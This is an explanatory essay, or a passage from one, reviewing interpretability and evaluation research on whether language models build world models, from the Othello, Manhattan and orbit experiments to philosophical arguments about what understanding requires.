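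The statistics of text contain a rough map, so "superficial statistics" and "a map" are not really alternatives. This supports Ilya Sutskever's description of text as a projection of the world. It also means that a network can acquire a map easily, so the evidence for step 2 has to come from what the network does with the map.

### Following an answer through the network

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to follow the steps by which an LLM reaches an answer. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a replacement for part of the network, built from "features" that more often correspond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features are active and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. The replacement only approximates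 the LLM, so the graph is a hypothesis, which they test by changing the same features in the original LLM.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

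A stored link between Dallas and Austin could explain the original answer but not the new one, because the prompt had not changed. The model must have looked up the capital of whatever state its activity represented. The researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so a single answer can involve both recall and something more like reasoning.

When asked to continue a poem after a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the line began, although an LLM that produces one token at a time could have started the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had represented alternative endings in advance and fitted the words in between to one of them.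 This is somewhat like Craik's organism trying out possible actions, except that the model was predicting its own text and not an event in the world.

These are selected cases. The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs capture only part of the mechanism. The interventions show that an LLM can reason through an unstated intermediate fact, but not how often it does so.

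### Collections of heuristics

A network can use internal representations and still rely on heuristics. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives the example of a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs. It learned to look for rulers, because they appeared more often next to malignant lesions in the training photographs. A probe for rulers would presumably have succeeded, and an edit that added a ruler would have changed the diagnosis. To show understanding, researchers therefore need to find a representation that the network uses and that also represents the structure that makes the answers right.

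Othello-GPT's board passes this test better than the ruler does, but the network doesn't seem to rely on the board alone. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the legal moves appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and increasingly so towards the end. This suggests that the network doesn't always work out the whole board before the legal moves. They suggest that it has simpler rules for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. It might check whether a square is empty and has certain neighbours. Yet edits to the board still worked in the endgame, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board and the simpler rules together.

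Anthropic researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the total at roughly 92 while another computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

This method can be correct even though critics can fairly call it a pair of heuristics. If the estimate always narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the last digit determines which one is right. If the estimate is too rough, the method fails, and the answer would typically be wrong by ten. Whether the network has heuristics or a world model therefore depends partly on the range of cases the method covers. A collection of local rules that covers every case, for reasons connected with how numbers work, is hard to distinguish from a model.

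### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

A network may represent a fact but be able to use it for only one purpose, as with the table of a robot's first moves. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) argues that LLMs have a small set of representations that many processes can use.

They look for concepts that the model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so. If you slightly change the activity h at layer ℓ, the later layers carry the change forward to the final layer, at the present token and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records these effects. On a single prompt the effects depend on what the prompt is about, so the researchers average them over a thousand prompts:

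J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the token where the change is made, and t′ is the position where its effect appears. They then score every token in the vocabulary with

scores = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h ) )

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activity into token scores, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are the ones that this activity generally tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. Since nobody trains it on labelled answers, it can't learn the answers from them as a probe might.

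When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but in the middle layers the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. On other prompts, the lens showed the biological function of a protein given only as a raw sequence, and showed that some code contained a bug.

Only a few of these concepts are strongly active at once. They make up a part of the model's activity that the researchers call the J-space and compare to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a workspace that all of them can access. The J-space appears to play a similar role. Once "France" is active in it, for example, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the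 continent. When researchers suppress the J-space, the model still writes fluently and makes many automatic inferences, but does poorly at more complex reasoning.

If the model reasons with concepts that it might express later, then training it in what it would say should change what it does. The researchers also tested this prediction by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without any interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the newly implanted concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

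They acknowledge that the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and they think it captures the workspace only approximately. They don't claim that LLMs have the brain's whole architecture. The brain relies on loops that send signals back, whereas an LLM processes each token in one pass. They take no position on whether LLMs have subjective experience.

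Outside scrutiny has only begun. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, to write a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). They exchanged questions with one of the researchers while writing it, and the researchers were still revising their paper. Dehaene and Naccache provided a useful expert check, but they didn't replicate the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

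The flexibility of the J-space matters more to the argument about understanding than its resemblance to a brain, because flexibility is direct evidence that some of an LLM's information is available for more than one task. But a set of active words does not amount to a world model. "France", "Germany" and "invasion" could all be active without showing who invaded whom. The model may well encode that elsewhere, and the basic lens would not reveal it.

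### From the present state to the next one

All the representations described so far encode either a current state or a fact the model needs for its answer. None of them is a transition function. Othello-GPT shows how a network can have a state representation without one, since choosing a legal move requires information about the present board but not about the board that results.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested prediction directly by using LLMs to simulate the environment in which an agent acts. When the agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, the LLM has to predict the text that the real program would return and whether the task is now complete. The five environments cover household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and software tools (StableToolBench).

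The researchers prompted some LLMs with instructions alone, or with instructions and three examples. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on records of an agent's actions and their results. The training data consisted of 40,000 records for each of the first three environments, 70,000 for WebShop, and 160,000 single exchanges for StableToolBench. The first three columns of numbers show how often a model's prediction exactly matched the real result.

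| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Consistency ratio after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The consistency ratio measures whether small errors build up. An agent carries out a whole task inside the LLM's simulation, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. They divide the success rate of these replays by the agent's normal success rate. In ALFWorld, the replays succeeded almost as often as the agent normally does. In WebShop, they succeeded only two-thirds as often, because search results are too varied for the LLM to predict reliably.

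Some failures also do not show up in averages. In TextWorld, the agent GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside Qwen's simulation, but only 69 percent of those solutions worked in the real game.

The low scores without training may be misleading too, because they depend partly on wording. GPT-5 scored 13 percent in SciWorld without examples, well below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, but 49 percent after seeing three. It is unlikely to have learned the physics of SciWorld from three examples, so its earlier predictions were probably reasonable but in the wrong words. In TextWorld, the researchers treat exact matching as a lower bound, because different wordings can describe the same state.

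This is good evidence that an LLM can learn something close to a transition function and follow it over many steps. The researchers also found uses for it, such as checking an agent's risky actions before carrying them out. But the near-perfect results came from training on the same environment, and in ALFWorld and SciWorld the LLM also received a full description of the initial state. The researchers stress that the benefits depend on the environment's complexity and on how much of the possible behaviour the training covers. The results for models without this training give weaker support to the claim that ordinary text teaches an LLM to predict the consequences of actions. All these tests measure outputs, so they don't show whether the trained models compute the next state from a compact set of rules or from many special cases.

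### What an edit can prove

The interventions are the strongest evidence that networks use what they represent, but Richens and colleagues question them because researchers who train a probe choose in advance what to look for, such as the squares of a board, and supply the correct answers. This can make it unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. The random-network control and the linear code make it unlikely that the probe supplies Othello-GPT's world model, but the problem remains serious for the map of the world.

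Their second objection is that the reasoning may be circular. An intervention counts as a success if the network behaves as it should in the altered situation. But Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a system that adapts to enough such changes must already have a causal model. Researchers who assume that the network will adapt sensibly to their edits have therefore assumed most of what they want to prove.

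The warning applies to anyone who assumes this adaptation without testing it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested it by changing one square. The network could have kept choosing the old moves or produced nonsense, but it chose the right ones. The edit did not simply force a particular answer on the network, since changing a disc can make some moves legal and others illegal while leaving the rest unaffected, and the network got nearly all of these changes right.

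The circularity returns when someone generalises from these experiments. A thousand successful edits to single squares show that the network responds correctly to edits of that kind. Concluding that it has a causal model of the game means assuming that it would respond as well to edits nobody has tried, and that assumption needs its own evidence. The same applies to the swap from Texas to California, which changed one fact in one question. A network could also pass every test of this sort and still treat two lists of moves that lead to the same board as if they led to different ones.

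## Accurate predictions without a coherent world model

Two games of Othello can reach the same board through different moves. From then on the same moves are legal in both, so a network that works from the board should allow the same continuations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a test and applied it to networks that almost always predicted legal moves, and most of them failed. Their study has become the standard evidence against step 2, the inference from good performance to an internal model, although later work has changed what we can conclude from it.

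### Why legal moves prove little

Researchers had often checked only whether a network's top predicted move was legal. To show how weak this check can be, Vafa and colleagues describe a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins by getting four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column.

A predictor that ignores the board and picks a column at random gives a legal move in over 99 percent of states if each column holds 1,000 discs, because so few states have a full column. On a board with the usual six rows, its move would be legal about 86 percent of the time, averaged over all states. A taller board therefore improves the predictor's score without giving it any information about the state of the board.

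Vafa and colleagues prove that a network with a perfect score, meaning it allows exactly the legal next moves in every state, has recovered the whole system of states and rules. But a network can score almost perfectly and still be far from recovering that system.

Two states can differ in ways that only show up several moves later. Suppose two boards are identical except that the left column has room for three more discs on one and four on the other. All seven columns are open on both, so checking which next moves are legal can't tell the boards apart. Dropping four discs into the left column can, because that is legal on only one of them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in the 1950s for systems with finitely many states and fixed rules, guarantees that any two states that really differ can be told apart by some sequence like this.

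### Two tests of coherence

The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. A program uses the network to generate 30 continuations of the first sequence, allowing only moves to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1 percent. It then checks whether each of these moves also has a probability of at least 1 percent after the second sequence. The pair fails if any move falls below that threshold.

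The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks for continuations that the network allows after one sequence but not the other. Its precision score is the share of these differences that are real, and its recall score is the share of real differences that the network reproduces.

A network needs to pass both tests. The random Connect-4 predictor would score perfectly on the compression test because it allows every move after every sequence, but its recall on the distinction test would be zero.

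The compression test is also strict. If each of the 30 continuations had an independent 2.3 percent chance of failing, about half of all pairs would fail. A score of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that the network treats the two histories differently half the time.

### Directions around Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them. Each training example gave the networks the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or southwest, but no map.

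The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of route: shortest routes, "noisy" shortest routes that simulated traffic, and random walks. In the detour experiments, they sometimes replaced the network's predicted turn with another legal turn from which the taxi could still reach its destination.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
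| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction: precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction: recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Valid routes, 75% adversarial detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

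An adversarial detour uses the legal turn that the network considered least likely.

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of places, but it could hardly cope with detours. When each turn had a 1 percent chance of a detour, only 69 percent of its routes were valid. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and at that rate roughly two-thirds of routes of that length would have no detour, so a single detour must usually have been enough to make a route invalid.

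The random-walk network did much better. Summaries that give one verdict on "the model" leave this out. The network's training routes wandered all over the city, so it had to learn what to do after almost any turn. It told different states apart almost perfectly, and replacing one turn in ten did not hurt its performance, but its compression score was only 50 percent.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Their program kept the real intersections and added real streets as long as the directions fitted them. When a network made an illegal turn, the program added the false street that fitted the largest number of subsequent directions. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the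 network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors were more than random mistakes in using a correct map.

Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the AI is "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn".

### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the random-walk network, and they think the network fails because it loses track of its position on that map.

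The researchers could read the current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for nearly every intersection. They then edited the activity to "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. For 99 percent of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then correctly took the taxi to its destination in at least one situation. They also activated the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersections' patterns grew most. The correct next intersection's pattern grew most for 77 percent of streets and was among the top five for 93 percent.

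The network also represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The failures come from the way the network stores the map. It has only 1,600 numbers at each layer for more than 4,500 intersections, so it has to represent them with overlapping patterns. The pattern for the taxi's current intersection is usually strong enough for the network to choose a legal turn. It weakens when the taxi has already driven a long way but is still far from its goal, a situation the network rarely encountered in training. The pattern for another intersection can then interfere, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. In the four types of failure that account for most illegal moves, removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal move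 by 63 to 90 percent.

This may also explain the bizarre reconstructed map. A network that no longer tracks the route's position correctly may produce directions that fit a different place, which forces the program to draw a street to that place. In the control, each changed direction was an isolated error, and the rest of the route still followed real streets from the right place.

Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, the network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, the score dropped from 98 to 17 percent. So the low score seems to reflect how difficult the rest of the ride is, rather than a failure to recognise that the two routes lead to the same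 place.

I find this convincing for the random-walk network, although the test of its streets leaves considerable room for error and requires only one successful teleport per intersection. It explains much less about the networks trained on shortest routes, which also did badly on the distinction test. But it does show that incoherent behaviour, like accurate behaviour, doesn't settle whether a network has a world model.

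### Board games and determined opponents

Vafa and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in Othello. They tested two networks from earlier research, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. The second network is Othello-GPT, in which researchers had already found and edited a representation of the board.

| | Championship games | Synthetic games |
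|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0% | 98% |
| Distinction: precision | 65% | 99% |
| Distinction: recall | 27% | 100% |
| Valid games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games, 10% random detours | 5% | 97% |

Both networks play legally on their own, but only the network trained on synthetic games has a coherent model by these tests. Good players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games has little chance to learn which bad moves are legal. The researchers also took the boards for the compression test from random games, which look nothing like championship play. The championship network may therefore have a usable representation of the positions that experts reach and a poor one of other positions.

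Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a network will always play legally. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small networks on chess and had them play against a program that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. They call a network sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. None of the 24 was sound, although the networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary test games.

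One of the more reliable networks was trained on 16 million human games by ordinary next-token prediction. The program forced it into an illegal move in about 39 percent of games that began with openings from its training data. When games began with 60 random moves, the rate rose to 86 percent. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network had seemed reliable largely because it kept to familiar kinds of game.

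They also found that in most of the networks, the board that a probe could read had little effect on the choice of move. This seems to conflict with the successful edits in Othello-GPT. However, they attached their probes only to the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board, so their result is weak evidence that earlier layers don't use it.

### Learning something new from a few examples

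The tests so far check whether a network is consistent at the task it was trained for. But we also expect someone with a good model to use it for other things. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe to test this. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples allow both.

Imagine a counter that moves left and right along a line of five positions. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the position where it ends. If the network generalises by position, it should give the same label to all new sequences that end in the same place. The researchers repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and compute

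R = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here x and x′ are two sequences, φ gives a sequence's true state, and m is the fine-tuned network's predicted label. R measures whether the network gives the same label to sequences in the same state, and D measures whether it gives different labels to sequences in different states. After rescaling, a perfect score is 1 and an uninformative score is 0.

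On the five-position line, a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, always chose legal moves but scored only 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game had apparently not made the network generalise by board position. Instead, it tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones.

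Their further experiments partly qualify this. In these, they fine-tuned networks to predict whether a board had more black or white discs. The transformer already trained on Othello got 96 percent right, compared with 75 percent for the one that wasn't. So it had learned something useful about the board beyond the legal moves, even if it didn't readily generalise by board position from 100 examples.

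### Accurate orbits and no law of gravity

In the best-known experiment in the 2025 study, the researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here, because planets move so little between observations that simply repeating the last position would give about 0.998. But the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was still about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's.

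Had it learned Newton's mechanics? The researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers, on the predicted strength of the force. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

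The experiment shows that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law. Symbolic regression will find some formula for almost any numbers, including bad guesses, so the strange formulas it found don't show that the network calculates double cosines.

Liu and colleagues asked why the network failed, and found that they could get different results with three fairly simple changes.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together, and it learned this badly. No network can calculate a force that depends on distance without a good representation of distance. Liu and colleagues solved this problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

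As a result, small errors built up when the network used its own predictions to make further ones, until the planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to earlier positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to recover from errors.

The network now predicted orbits well, but it still did so more like Kepler than like Newton. The last change was to limit how many past positions it could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position roughly as

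rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM (rₜ / |rₜ|³) Δt²

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. Two past positions are therefore enough, but only if you work out the force. With a hundred positions, you can fit an ellipse and follow it round.

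Linear probes found just this difference:

| Past positions available | R² for force (Newton) | R² for shape of ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given more past positions also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose the more accurate network would therefore have chosen Kepler's, which suggests that better prediction won't automatically lead to deeper theories.

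This supports the view that transformers can learn such theories at all. However, Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and in a new field nobody would know what limit to set. All their simulated planets also orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network didn't have to learn how force depends on mass. They also admit that a probe shows only that the force is present in the network's activity, and the network doesn't output a law.

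Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) propose a more general change in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have to summarise the past. They train it to predict the next token and also to produce internal states from which a small additional network can predict the next internal state, given only the current state and the next token. They prove that if a network does both perfectly, its internal states must contain everything in the past that matters for the future. Real training is never perfect, but they report that their method gave more compact representations and better planning than ordinary training.

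### What carries over to frontier LLMs

These networks are tiny by current standards, and each learned from only one kind of sequence, whereas an LLM's training text includes street maps, chess manuals and physics textbooks. An LLM can also write down the taxi's position after each turn, while the Manhattan network had to keep track of it internally. We can therefore infer very little about the best LLMs of 2026 from these failure rates.

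The problem with judging by legal moves also applies to LLMs, since it depends on the test and not on the size of the network. The training data probably has a similar effect too. Most of what people write is more like championship Othello than random play, because people mostly describe sensible actions. An LLM might therefore model ordinary situations well but do poorly on situations that follow from odd mistakes. Reinforcement learning could reduce this weakness, because it makes an LLM deal with the results of its own errors.

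There is some direct evidence about older LLMs. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked about up to five further statements. It judged all of them consistently for only 21 percent of the states tested, even though it could reason in writing before answering. If its errors were independent, that would mean agreement on about 73 percent of individual statements. The highest score was 53 percent, for Qwen 1.5 110B. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40 percent, but its table gives this figure.)

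In 2025 they also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, and asked them to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the LLMs had to notice that Newton's law applied. All three could surely have stated the law if asked, which makes this similar to potemkin understanding. But the experiment used only five solar systems, which is too few to support much.

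None of these studies ran the compression or distinction test on an LLM from 2026. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it examines explicit models that the LLMs wrote to describe situations. In one group of cases, each LLM had 11 models that passed the same validity checks. Chance events appeared in 10 of Claude's and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This difference doesn't show that either LLM is incoherent, because two people might also describe one situation differently.

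A better test would be easy to design for programming. Researchers could prepare two long edit histories that leave a project with exactly the same files, give an LLM one or the other, and ask what will happen when the program runs. If the answers often differed between the two histories, the LLM would be relying on the history rather than the project's present state. Researchers should ask each question several times, because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently.

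### Whether people would pass

If coherence is the standard, we should also ask how well people meet it. Our mental maps contain errors. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno east of San Diego, although it is farther west. People seem to rely on the rule of thumb that Nevada is east of California, where a real map would have given them the right answer.

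People's intuitive physics is also inconsistent. Michael McCloskey and colleagues reported in 1980 that many students expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, although it would go straight. In 1986 Mary Kaiser and colleagues found that people did better when the question was about water from a curved hose. The same law covers both cases, so people who answer them differently are not applying one law. In this respect they resemble the orbit network.

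People would probably fail the Manhattan tests. If you read taxi drivers a list of sixty compass directions and asked which turns were possible next, most would lose track long before the end. We would conclude that they couldn't follow their position on their mental map of the city under these conditions, not that they had no map. Beckmann and colleagues say something close to this about the random-walk network. Drivers can also look at street signs, while the network receives only the list of turns.

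Some incoherence is compatible with having a world model, and critics who demand perfect coherence from an LLM are setting a standard that people can't meet. But the kind of failure matters. Someone who is wrong about where Reno is can still drive there, and a driver who knows a city can recover from one wrong turn, which the network trained on shortest routes usually couldn't do.

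## Whether a world model amounts to understanding

Suppose better tests removed these doubts and showed that some system used an accurate and coherent model of its surroundings for all its predictions. We would still need step 3 of the argument, from having such a model to understanding. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor is a reason to think that this step fails for at least some models, so what else does a system need in order to understand?

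In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even a good world model can leave out much of what people mean by understanding. They define a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They argue that having such a model is not the same as understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of understanding, so the paper doesn't offer one and instead discusses three cases in which someone with only a world model would miss the point.

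### A computer made of dominoes

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up shortly after they fall, so that signals can run along rows, split, join and go round in loops. The computer tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, you place 641 dominoes end to end in an input row and push the first one. A "divisor" row falls if the machine finds a divisor, and a "prime" row falls if it doesn't.

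Someone points to a domino in the divisor row and asks why it never falls. A system that tracks every domino can answer that its neighbours never fall, and neither do theirs. It could trace this back to the first push without mentioning that 641 is prime, which is the explanation the person needs.

A defender of world models could add primality to the model as a state connected to the two rows. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this move and object that if states can be as abstract as we like, the framework can absorb any counterexample and no longer explains much, because the defender has put the understanding into the states.

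This is a fair complaint about the framework, but a claim about a particular system could still be tested. A system that tracks only dominoes has to simulate the whole cascade again for 643, and start from scratch if someone builds the same test out of water pipes. A system that represents primality can use that representation in both cases. Researchers could look for the representation, change it, and see whether the system's predictions for both machines change. The system still needs to track the dominoes, because if someone glues one to the table, the machine may give a wrong answer, and you can't predict that from the fact that 641 is prime. Someone who understands the machine can use both descriptions and knows when each applies.

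### Checking a proof

The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares.

For such a prime p, consider all the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which

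x² + 4yz = p

For 13 there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a complicated rule that turns each triple into a triple from the same list, and applying it twice gives back the original triple. The rule therefore pairs up the triples, except for any it leaves unchanged. When p is prime it leaves exactly one unchanged, which for 13 is (1, 1, 3), so the number of triples is odd.

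A simpler rule swaps y and z. It also pairs the triples, and because the number of triples is odd, it must leave at least one unchanged. That triple has y = z, so p = x² + (2y)². For 13, the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

Many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but still struggle to understand it, because it is hard to see where the complicated rule comes from. Gupta and Pruthi use the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of abilities that come with understanding a proof, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a step was natural to try, and outlining the overall strategy. They argue that a model that only tracks the logical steps has none of these abilities.

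The defender could reply that the model should also cover changes to the proof. For example, 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 but isn't prime. The complicated rule leaves two of its four triples unchanged and the swap leaves none unchanged, so 21 is not the sum of two squares. A system that could work this out would have found where the proof depends on p being prime, which is a large part of finding the key step. To explain why anyone would try the complicated rule, it would also need a model of what mathematicians were looking for and which methods they knew.

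### What Bohr wanted to explain

In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that they jump between them. He introduced the jumps to explain why heated elements give off light in sharp lines of particular colours, when classical physics predicted a continuous spectrum. An electron that drops to a lower orbit releases a fixed amount of energy, which determines the colour of the light. A system could simulate these jumps perfectly, but the philosopher Karl Popper held that someone who didn't know why Bohr had introduced them would still not understand the theory.

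The defender could again enlarge the model, this time to include the earlier theories and what they failed to predict. This case also threatens step 3 less than the other two do. Popper was writing about understanding a theory, whereas step 3 is about understanding the part of the world that the system models. You can understand Bohr's theory very well without having an accurate model of atoms, because physicists have long since replaced his orbits.

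LLMs may have the opposite problem to the simulator. Textbooks usually introduce Bohr's theory together with the spectral lines, so an LLM is likely to have learned what the theory was for. It is less obvious that an LLM could work out a spectral line that no textbook lists.

### Using an explanation

In all three cases, the system lacks an explanation it could give and use. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, philosophers broadly agree that understanding something involves grasping how its parts are connected, not merely knowing many facts about it.

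The philosophers Alison Hills and Henk de Regt emphasise what this grasp enables someone to do. Hills holds that someone who understands why something is so can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion when the reasons are different. De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they know how to use. Knowing how to use a theory includes seeing roughly what it implies without a full calculation.

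A world model might provide these abilities, but only if the system can use the model for more than its usual predictions. We can also test for them without looking inside the system, by questioning it as Turing's examiner does. Questions about new cases matter most, because a student can memorise an explanation as easily as a definition.

### Beliefs that guide action

Someone who understands why a bridge collapsed normally believes that it collapsed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think this depends on whether LLMs have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act.

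Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that LLMs have representations. Different philosophers have required that a representation carry information about a thing, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. They argue that LLMs meet all five conditions. Besides Othello-GPT, they cite work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. The networks' activity came to reflect how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. It also contained information about the future that the networks didn't need for predicting the next token.

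Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action. On many theories, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true, so an accurate map that never helped a system achieve anything would not be a belief. LLM agents that write software seem to do much better than that, since they divide a task into parts, make a plan, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point to three complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without any memory of earlier ones, and training seems to produce prompt-dependent tendencies rather than a unified set of goals.

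The complication about goals seems fairly weak. Other people set a court interpreter's task, yet she has beliefs about what the witness said. In ARC-AGI-3, the system also has to work out the goal for itself. Memory depends largely on the software around an LLM, as GPT-6 Astra's results on that benchmark showed. But keeping beliefs for months requires much more than remembering reasoning during a game.

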